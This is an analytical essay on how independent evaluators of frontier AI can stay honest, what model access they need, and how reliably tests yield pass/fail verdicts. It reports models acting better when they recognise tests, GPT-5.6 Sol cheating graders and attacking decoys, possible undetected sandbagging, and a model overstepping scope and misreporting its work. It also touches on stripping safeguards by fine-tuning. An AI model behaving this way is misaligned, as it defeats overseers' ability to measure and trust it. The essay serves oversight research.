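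A higher rating can still be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and pointed out that a contract with the borrower should also give the agency private information. By his measures, agencies that charged borrowers became better at predicting default, and predicted it earlier, relative to agencies that charged investors. He therefore interpreted the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues had found as a sign of better information.

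These findings are compatible, because private information could have helped S&P rank bonds correctly while commercial pressure raised the ratings of its most valuable customers. Embedded evaluators face a similar tradeoff, since a close relationship with an AI company gives them access to more information but also means they have more to lose if it ends.

Research on later ratings is just as mixed. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge borrowers. Of those three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

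There is better evidence that rating agencies favored some kinds of security over others. According to a research summary from the journal Review of Finance, agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever kind brought in the most revenue. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance (securities built out of pools of loans) as from corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds.

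Investors can want a flattering rating too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so an upgrade lets them hold a high-interest bond with less capital. The evidence is thin because the paper is an unpublished draft about one agency.

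### Supply-chain auditors

Large retailers and brands send auditors to check working conditions in the factories that supply them. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what makes such auditors miss or omit violations. It draws on the records of 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The study compares audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories, such as size, could not distort the results.

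When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations than teams that didn't. Short and colleagues suggested that returning auditors recheck the problems they already know about and come to share the managers' view. Bribery could also explain part of the effect, and the data can't be used to separate these causes. The finding about returning auditors is a concern for embedded evaluators, who go back to the same company every day.

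The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. In interviews, auditors said that the mainly female workforce spoke more openly to women. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a member with a graduate degree made no detectable difference. More experienced auditors found more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before.

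These results are less certain than those from Gujarat because nobody checked how many violations there really were. When a team reports fewer violations, the researchers infer that it overlooked some. They also didn't assign payers or auditors at random, although the auditing company told them that it chose teams mostly by language and availability. The 8% here isn't comparable with the 80% in Gujarat, which measures false reports and results from several changes made at once.

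### Examiners inside banks

All of these auditors visit a site and leave. American bank supervisors keep some examiners at the largest banks more or less permanently, and Anthropic has used these examiners as a model for its own embedded evaluators. There is much less research on whether working inside a bank makes examiners lenient than on the effects of payment.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), the best study of bank examiners' leniency, compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks under the same rules. The comparison is possible because the two take turns examining state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly undid this by upgrading them more often. Where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones,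 more banks failed and fewer repaid the government assistance they had received.

State examiners take no fee that depends on a good rating, and the economists found no support for the idea that they were trying to get jobs at the banks. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. A national AI institute could treat a company the same way if its government regards that company as an economic asset. But the study covers periodic examinations of mostly smaller banks, so it doesn't show how working inside a bank full time affects an examiner.

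The evidence on resident inspectors comes mainly from official reviews of individual failures. In 2004, staff of a US Senate subcommittee investigated Riggs Bank in Washington, which had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money. They concluded that the federal examiner in charge of the bank had apparently become more of an advocate for it than an arm's-length regulator. He had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering, and he later took a job there. Congress responded that year with a law that makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they have examined. AEF-1 mostly calls for disclosure rather than a waiting period of this kind.

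After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Staff told him that supervisors deferred to the banks and depended on them for information. One said he had seen examiners start to take the bank's side, a problem known as capture, within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied on interviews and had no comparison group of examiners who worked outside the banks, so his evidence can't show how much working inside them contributed to capture.

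Some research on other government inspectors supports the worry about familiarity. Short and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, which found that inspectors imposed milder penalties on companies they had an ongoing relationship with, and that larger groups of inspectors were stricter. If the same holds in AI, five embedded evaluators should be stricter than one, even apart from the extra work they can do.

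### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, normally at least two per site. Its regulations, worded much like the AI pledges, require the plant's owner to give resident inspectors an office and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The owner's staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

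The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that inspectors will become attached to a plant if they stay long enough, so it limits them to seven years at one site. Inspectors can't own shares in the companies they regulate, and their managers visit the site to check that they remain objective. Plant owners fund most of the agency's budget through compulsory fees, but an owner that dislikes an inspector can't withhold the money or pick a replacement.

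None of this proves that seven years is the right limit, or that rotation works. It would help to compare plants whose inspectors have just arrived with plants whose inspectors are about to leave. Short and colleagues list several studies that found government inspectors applying the same rules unevenly, including Feinstein's 1989 study of American nuclear plants.

Inspectors can miss a serious problem even when they are on site every day. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin layer of stainless steel to hold back the pressure. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. An NRC task force concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. AI evaluators with full access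 to a company's messages and logs could easily fail in the same way, because they will have far more material than they can read.

### How much of this applies to AI

The same audit firms reported differently under different rules. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. AI companies would do well to let someone else choose their evaluators and to accept surprise re-checks, even if they trust their current ones.

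Rotation is harder to copy. The supply-chain study supports replacing the individuals on a team, which METR or Faculty could do without giving up the contract. Duflo and colleagues added that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's business, as they probably would at a frontier AI company. METR is also small, and if it moved its best people off Anthropic every year, it would soon have nobody left who both knew the company and was new enough to be impartial.

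The re-checks worked in Gujarat because anyone with the right equipment can measure dust in a chimney. The colleges used the same method at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor, and where their readings were systematically higher, the economists could conclude that the auditors were lying. A disagreement between two AI evaluators would prove much less, because honest teams can disagree too. Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be especially risky because, with no true reading to compare against, the bonus would go to the evaluator who best guessed the second team's findings.

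Gujarat also had a fixed pollution limit, which the auditors had not written and the plants could not change. The fraud was easy to see because hundreds of readings clustered just below that limit. AI companies mostly write their own thresholds, and a company may have only a few important evaluations a year, far too few for such a pattern to appear.

Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could have a plant's electricity cut off, and pollution fell mainly at plants that had reason to fear this. American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also work for agencies that can impose penalties, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. Better incentives might make the evaluators' reports as honest as the Gujarat audits became, but the company could still change very little in response, as did the plants that were slightly over the limit.

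## What deeper access lets an evaluator find

Even an honest, well-funded evaluator of a frontier model can examine only what the company makes available, and it can't test some safety claims without the right access.

### Which claims each kind of access can test

Suppose Larkspur makes several safety claims about its model, Heron. For each kind of access, the table gives one claim that an evaluator could test with it and one that needs something else. Testing a claim here means having a fair chance of finding out that it is false, since evaluators can rarely prove a claim true.

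| Access | A claim the evaluator can test | A claim that needs something else |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the public model | Heron refuses ordinary requests to write malware | Heron lacks the skill to write malware |
| A version without safeguards | Heron lacks the skill to write malware | The safeguards on the public version work |
| Visible reasoning | Heron fails hacking tasks because it gets stuck, not because it declines to try | Heron's written reasoning reveals everything that drives its behaviour |
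| Weights and internal activity | Heron doesn't behave well merely because it recognises tests | Larkspur's staff follow the release procedure |
| Training checkpoints and data | Larkspur removed instructions for growing dangerous viruses from the training data | Heron can't work out those instructions from what remains |
| Monitoring logs | Staff looked into every alarm within a day | The monitoring software catches all serious misbehaviour |
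| Internal messages and interviews | Managers didn't overrule the safety team to release Heron on time | Heron is as safe as the managers believe |

Querying a model means sending it inputs and reading its outputs. One working piece of malware proves that Heron can write malware, but a thousand refusals don't prove that it can't, since another wording might succeed. An outsider who sees only a refusal can't easily tell whether Heron lacks the skill, Larkspur trained it to refuse, or a separate filter blocked the answer.

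Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version of their model that they haven't trained to refuse. Testing that version of Heron with the filters off measures what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Getting past them may not be hard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. An evaluator who can fine-tune Heron, meaning train it further on chosen examples, can try this before a criminal does.

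Visible reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before it answers. It can show whether Heron tried to break into a network and got stuck, or never tried. But Casper and colleagues noted that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models made them, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't rule out a harmful cause for a decision.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it handles a particular input. Casper and colleagues used sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases, to show what access to weights and activations could add. An evaluator could query Heron and collect many political conversations in which it didn't pander. It would be stronger evidence against sycophancy if nothing in Heron's activations distinguished conservative users from liberal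 ones, because a model can't tailor its answers to a difference that its activations don't represent. This is hard to show, since an unsuccessful search may only mean that the search tool is poor.

Evaluators can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that the developer saves during training, to see when an unwanted behavior appeared. The training data may show where it came from. Outside researchers have found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets after others had overlooked it.

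Logs show what a model did in real use and which alarms it set off, but they miss anything the software didn't record. Messages and interviews can reveal whether the company does what its documents describe. For example, an engineer may remember that everyone skipped a step the night before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, acknowledges that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from how a system performs under stress.

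### The argument against black-box audits

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked almost entirely with black-box access. The paper contrasts this with white-box access, which lets auditors see a model's weights and activations and fine-tune it. Grey-box access gives access to only some of the internals. The paper also introduces "outside-the-box" access to material around a model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

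Much of the case for white-box access rests on gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. Without them, a tester learns little from a failed attempt to make a model misbehave. Gradients show how to change the input so that the next attempt comes closer. Researchers can therefore search systematically for inputs that cause misbehavior, including some that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think to type.

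This advantage is clearest for models that process images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed gradually. Outsiders can also gain some of it by developing white-box attacks on openly available models and then trying them on closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits, arguing that they produce concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any model whatever its design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It calls black-box access the necessary minimum, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that it is not enough. But it also treats query results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, and newer models have made that assumption unsafe.

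### When a model recognises the test

Many recent models can detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume this happens in every black-box evaluation. Apollo tests models for deception and would use the access it asks for, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it supports the argument with experiments.

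Suppose Heron misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 1% of them. More tests of the same kind will only measure that 1% more precisely.

Apollo and OpenAI jointly edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Since the two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, editing alone probably doesn't explain the changes. An evaluator who could only query the model or read its reasoning could not have run this experiment.

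Evaluators who read only a model's written reasoning also miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic analysed the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. In another analysis, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into text and found signs of test recognition 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test. Nobody knows the true rates, so it is hard to say how many cases such tools miss or wrongly flag.

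Anthropic also used steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. In Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common when Anthropic reduced the activity associated with recognising tests. Steering can have other effects too, so the increase doesn't show exactly how much misbehaviour the ordinary tests had missed.

Apollo Research asks companies to give outside evaluators access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks that if a company's own testers use steering or any other deep access, outsiders get the equivalent unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. This is a shrewd rule because a company can hardly call a method impractical after using it. The rule helps outside evaluators least at companies whose own testers use little deep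 access.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models or from developers studying their own models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that outside evaluators had not yet tried such methods on closed models. They also criticized the lack of a common way to describe the access evaluators did receive. Their taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it, and time, then combines the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

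| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without safeguards; raw reasoning; filters on or off | The developer's standing instructions to the model; sensitive topics in the training data; assertions about internal test results; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
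| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; probabilities of outputs; responses of the filters | Detailed test methods; settings for tools and for generating text | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; freer fine-tuning; the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

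More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Suppose Heron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a certain dangerous answer. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, while one who can read the output probabilities can calculate the risk directly. This access can therefore save a rushed evaluator time. But Charnock and colleagues warned against treating the three dimensions as interchangeable. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find by querying even if the evaluator has the full training data.

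In practice, outside evaluators often got less than AL1, the lowest level of access. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below AL1's 20 business days. But OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses, which helped the testers look for new ones. Charnock and colleagues concluded that AL2 was clearly within reach.

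The right-hand column of the table refers to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Charnock and colleagues say the Code calls for "appropriate" access, which a company can provide through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. They matched their access levels to these standards themselves and warned that meeting best practice or the state of the art doesn't necessarily satisfy the Code.

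The match may be too lenient. The Code's safety appendices, which appear in *AI Act Documents*, require "adequate access", which can include activations and gradients "as appropriate". In the taxonomy, only AL3 gives full access to both. The appendices also require at least state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and testing its safeguards. If such a technique needs activations, a company could struggle to argue that AL1 is adequate.

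Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access on the same terms as internal ones, apart from a provision on background checks. But companies that sign the Code don't have to use outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one they have assessed, or if they search early and still can't find anyone qualified.

### Four levels of confidence in an audit

An access level describes what the company opens up, not how far the public can rely on the result. Larkspur could open Heron's weights to an evaluator for a month and then release a different version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an auditor still has to take on trust. Its many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo.

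AAL-1 gives limited assurance. Auditors spend a few weeks querying several versions of one system, reading its reasoning, switching filters on and off, and reviewing selected documents. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that Heron can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They mostly take Larkspur's statements at face value, and can miss abilities that only more sophisticated methods would reveal.

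AAL-2 gives moderate assurance and takes months. Auditors get grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs and interviews with staff from several departments. They repeat some of Larkspur's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. This should reveal careless work and selective reporting of good results, at least in the areas they sample.

AAL-3 gives high assurance and requires a multi-year engagement with more than one auditor. The auditors have white-box access to every model, conduct continuous monitoring, and may examine anything that concerns them. They also check whether the company's use of computing power matches the training it has declared. AAL-4 gives very high assurance, and its auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. They rely on tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent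 teams, much as inspectors might verify an arms control treaty.

If Larkspur had secretly trained a second, more dangerous model for its own use, auditors at AAL-1 would probably never hear of it. At AAL-2, they would discover it only if it turned up in the documents or departments they sampled. At AAL-3, they would notice that Larkspur had used far more computing power than its declared training required. If Larkspur had also falsified its computing records, auditors would need AAL-4 to catch it, and even then an entirely new method of evasion might work.

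Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1m or more for AAL-2, and possibly several million dollars a year for the upper levels. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They based the levels mainly on expert judgement and on precedents in accounting and arms control, so the confidence attached to each level is still a prediction.

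Employee-like access should let evaluators see much more than AAL-1 does. But AAL-3 requires that evaluators have the authority to examine whatever concerns them, and few employees have that authority.

### What deep access can cost

Theft of the weights is the most serious danger. Anyone who copies Heron's weights can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards. An evaluator's partial access can also create this risk. Casper and colleagues thought that a small subset of the weights would reveal little, but that some combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model even without a full copy.

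Less sensitive information can still be valuable. The probabilities of a model's outputs can reveal its size and parts of its design, which competitors would like to know. An evaluator's notes on getting past a filter would help an attacker if leaked. Charnock and colleagues also considered the possibility of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack.

Logs of real use are especially useful because they show what Heron does outside tests, but opening them puts customers' privacy at risk. The logs contain whatever customers typed, perhaps including medical questions or confidential business plans, and those customers may never have agreed to let an outside evaluator read it. Deleting names helps, though people often identify themselves in other ways.

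Evaluations also take up staff time, because someone has to set up secure accounts, answer questions and find documents, often just when the company is preparing a release. The Frontier Model Forum says that fully repeating a company's tests takes substantial time and computing power. A longer evaluation can delay the release, and if Larkspur keeps changing Heron in the meantime, the evaluators may test a version that nobody will use.

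Charnock and colleagues considered leaks unlikely and thought companies could probably manage both the security risks and the burden on staff. Casper and colleagues added that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That comparison is fair for any one person, but evaluators work alongside employees rather than replacing them, so each one adds another person whom a thief could bribe or hack.

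### Protections and their price in independence

Companies can allow white-box analysis without handing over the weights. The evaluator sends instructions through an interface, the company's servers run the analysis, and only the results come back. The evaluator has to trust that the company ran the analysis on the right model and returned the true results. In one variant, evaluators develop a test on a mock model and submit it to run on the real one, which could reveal the test to the company in advance.

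Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of computer hardware, could reduce the need for trust by hiding the model's weights from the evaluator and the test from the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of this approach, but Brundage and colleagues reported that the trials covered only small systems not in commercial use.

The company laptop that Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators is a simpler protection. Monitored devices and access logs help a company discover who copied a secret file. But Larkspur could also use them to see which documents made the evaluators suspicious and which employees they talked to. If Larkspur could also read their tests, it could train Heron to pass them. The EU Code therefore forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outsiders' test runs without permission. Larkspur could still log access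 to files, but a separate security team could hold the logs and open them only when it suspected a leak.

On-site work keeps sensitive material in the building. Casper and colleagues cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. An AI company could provide a secure reading room and escort evaluators, but it would then control their entry, and employees might say less in front of an escort. A contract could instead give evaluators the immediate access that resident nuclear inspectors have by law.

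Companies can also limit each evaluator's access to what the task requires, using accounts that expire automatically. The Frontier Model Forum likewise wants evaluators to receive only the minimum information necessary. Such limits suit a narrow test, but an investigator often can't tell what information is necessary before seeing it. If Larkspur decides every access request, it can steer the investigation away from problems. Brundage and colleagues proposed rapid independent mediation for such disputes, and said that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

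Background checks can create a similar problem. The EU Code sensibly calls for them on contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, but a company that runs the checks itself could use them to exclude a critic.

Limits on working for rivals probably do the most damage to an evaluator's independence. An evaluator who visits several developers may carry ideas between them without meaning to, so a company may want to forbid work for rivals during the contract and for some time afterwards. But Brundage and colleagues noted that other industries often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to its independence. With so few frontier developers, an evaluator confined to one of them could easily depend on it for most of its income. The evaluator would also have less chance to notice that Larkspur's safeguards were weaker than everyone else's.

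Companies negotiating a merger use a milder protection called a clean team, whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. An evaluation organisation could assign different people to each developer, but METR is too small to form many separate teams.

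## How reliably an evaluation can yield a pass or a fail

A court or regulator can't impose consequences based on an evaluation until someone decides whether the results are a pass or a fail. Evaluators of frontier models usually report estimates with wide margins of error, and the company being evaluated has often set the pass mark.

### Who sets the pass mark

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but leaves the definitions to them. The EU Code similarly requires its signatories to define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

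Few thresholds contain a number. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The criterion doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. A numerical threshold can also leave room for dispute, as Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration in research has.

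Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold up under attack. Britain's AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it has tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so a pass mark that required perfect protection would fail them all. But the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A usable pass mark would therefore specify the amount of effort that safeguards must withstand, such as ten hours of expert attack. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

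A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The evaluator has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. METR built a similar argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, using its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR predicted that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, and judged that models at that level would be too weak to automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control.

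METR chose the 20-hour mark itself. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If that assurance was false, the verdict could be wrong even if every measurement was accurate.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an evaluator gives Heron 100 chances to break out of its test network, and Heron never tries. (These numbers are invented.) Heron's true rate of attempted break-outs could still be 3%. A model with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no attempt in 100 independent runs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper bound on Heron's rate is therefore about 3%.

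In general, after *n* clean runs the upper bound is the rate *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs. If Heron tries to break out even once, the evaluator needs about 470 runs to show the same thing. For a rate below 1 in 100,000, which might be the relevant one for a catastrophe, it takes about 300,000 clean runs.

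Requiring 300 runs without an attempt would also fail many models that meet the standard. If Heron's true rate were 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, it would still have a 45% chance of making at least one attempt in 300 runs and failing.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble the situations people care about. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted decoys in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether a model would attack those instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning that this result didn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The test covered only two planted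 services, and more runs would not show how Astra behaves elsewhere.

### How often a verdict would be wrong

Now suppose that 10% of frontier models are unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of the unsafe ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented too. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
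| Safe models | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All models | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 (47%) of the 170 models that fail are unsafe. Of the 830 that pass, 20 (2.4%) are unsafe. The test is informative, since a failure raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 47%. But a regulator who banned every model that failed would ban more safe models than unsafe ones.

The chance that a failed model is unsafe also depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. If 1% of models were unsafe, a failed model would have a 7% chance of being unsafe. If half were, that chance would be 89%, and 18% of the models that passed would be unsafe. Nobody knows what proportion of frontier models are unsafe. It is also hard to measure how often the tests err, because companies release few such models and there is seldom an independent way to establish which ones were unsafe.

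### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different estimates depending on how it scored cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work.

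The last column of this table shows what would happen if a hypothetical law restricted models with a time horizon above 20 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict under a 20-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
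| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail |

Sol's behaviour is the same in every row. It is reasonable to count cheating as failure, because a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But breaking into the grading system takes skill, and lawmakers writing a law about dangerous abilities might well want to count that skill. The wording of the prompt can also affect how often a model cheats, so it could change the verdict too.

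METR considered none of the three numbers robust, partly because its test suite has few long tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a 20-hour limit would fall in the range the suite measures least accurately.

METR nevertheless concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion was firmer than the time-horizon measurement, and a law tied to the time horizon alone would have ignored the better evidence. But a court may hesitate to rely on an expert's overall impression, especially when some of the scores behind it came from the developer.

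Cheating had much less effect on the verdict about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success, both far below 20 hours. A verdict is safer to rely on when every defensible way of scoring the test gives the same answer, as it did here.

### Why errors tend to favour a pass

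Under-elicitation means failing to draw out everything a model can do. An evaluator might give the model too little time or computing power, or a poor scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step). When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, its estimated time horizon fell below an hour, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. Faulty tasks can also lower the estimate, because a model can't complete an impossible task. Removing seven problematic tasks raised the main estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

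A time limit can hide an ability. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but that its median run took 42.6 hours. An evaluator who stopped each run after a day would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

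Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than the Institute had intended. Models may also have seen the answers to a published test in training, so after Astra got a perfect score on one hacking benchmark, OpenAI built another from 20 more recent flaws. Developers have a strong incentive to point out errors like these, but much less incentive to complain that a test was too easy to pass.

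If Heron can tell when it is being tested, its 3% upper bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. That finding came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra would choose to.

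METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Astra arrived about ten weeks later and misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests. It was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Better training or better concealment could explain these results.

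### The two Astra decisions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a working attack on a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. A company keener to avoid the Critical label could have argued that these two targets didn't amount to "many" critical systems.

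OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, but it allows release once those safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

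On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

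OpenAI therefore sold the model with the dangerous ability but held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for poor behaviour. This can make sense, because a company can restrict who uses a hacking ability, but a model that misreports its own work is a problem for every customer. Still, outsiders can't assess the decision to hold back Astra without knowing the scores or the passing threshold. If the threshold was the predecessor's score, Astra might have failed for being slightly worse than an unusually well-behaved model.

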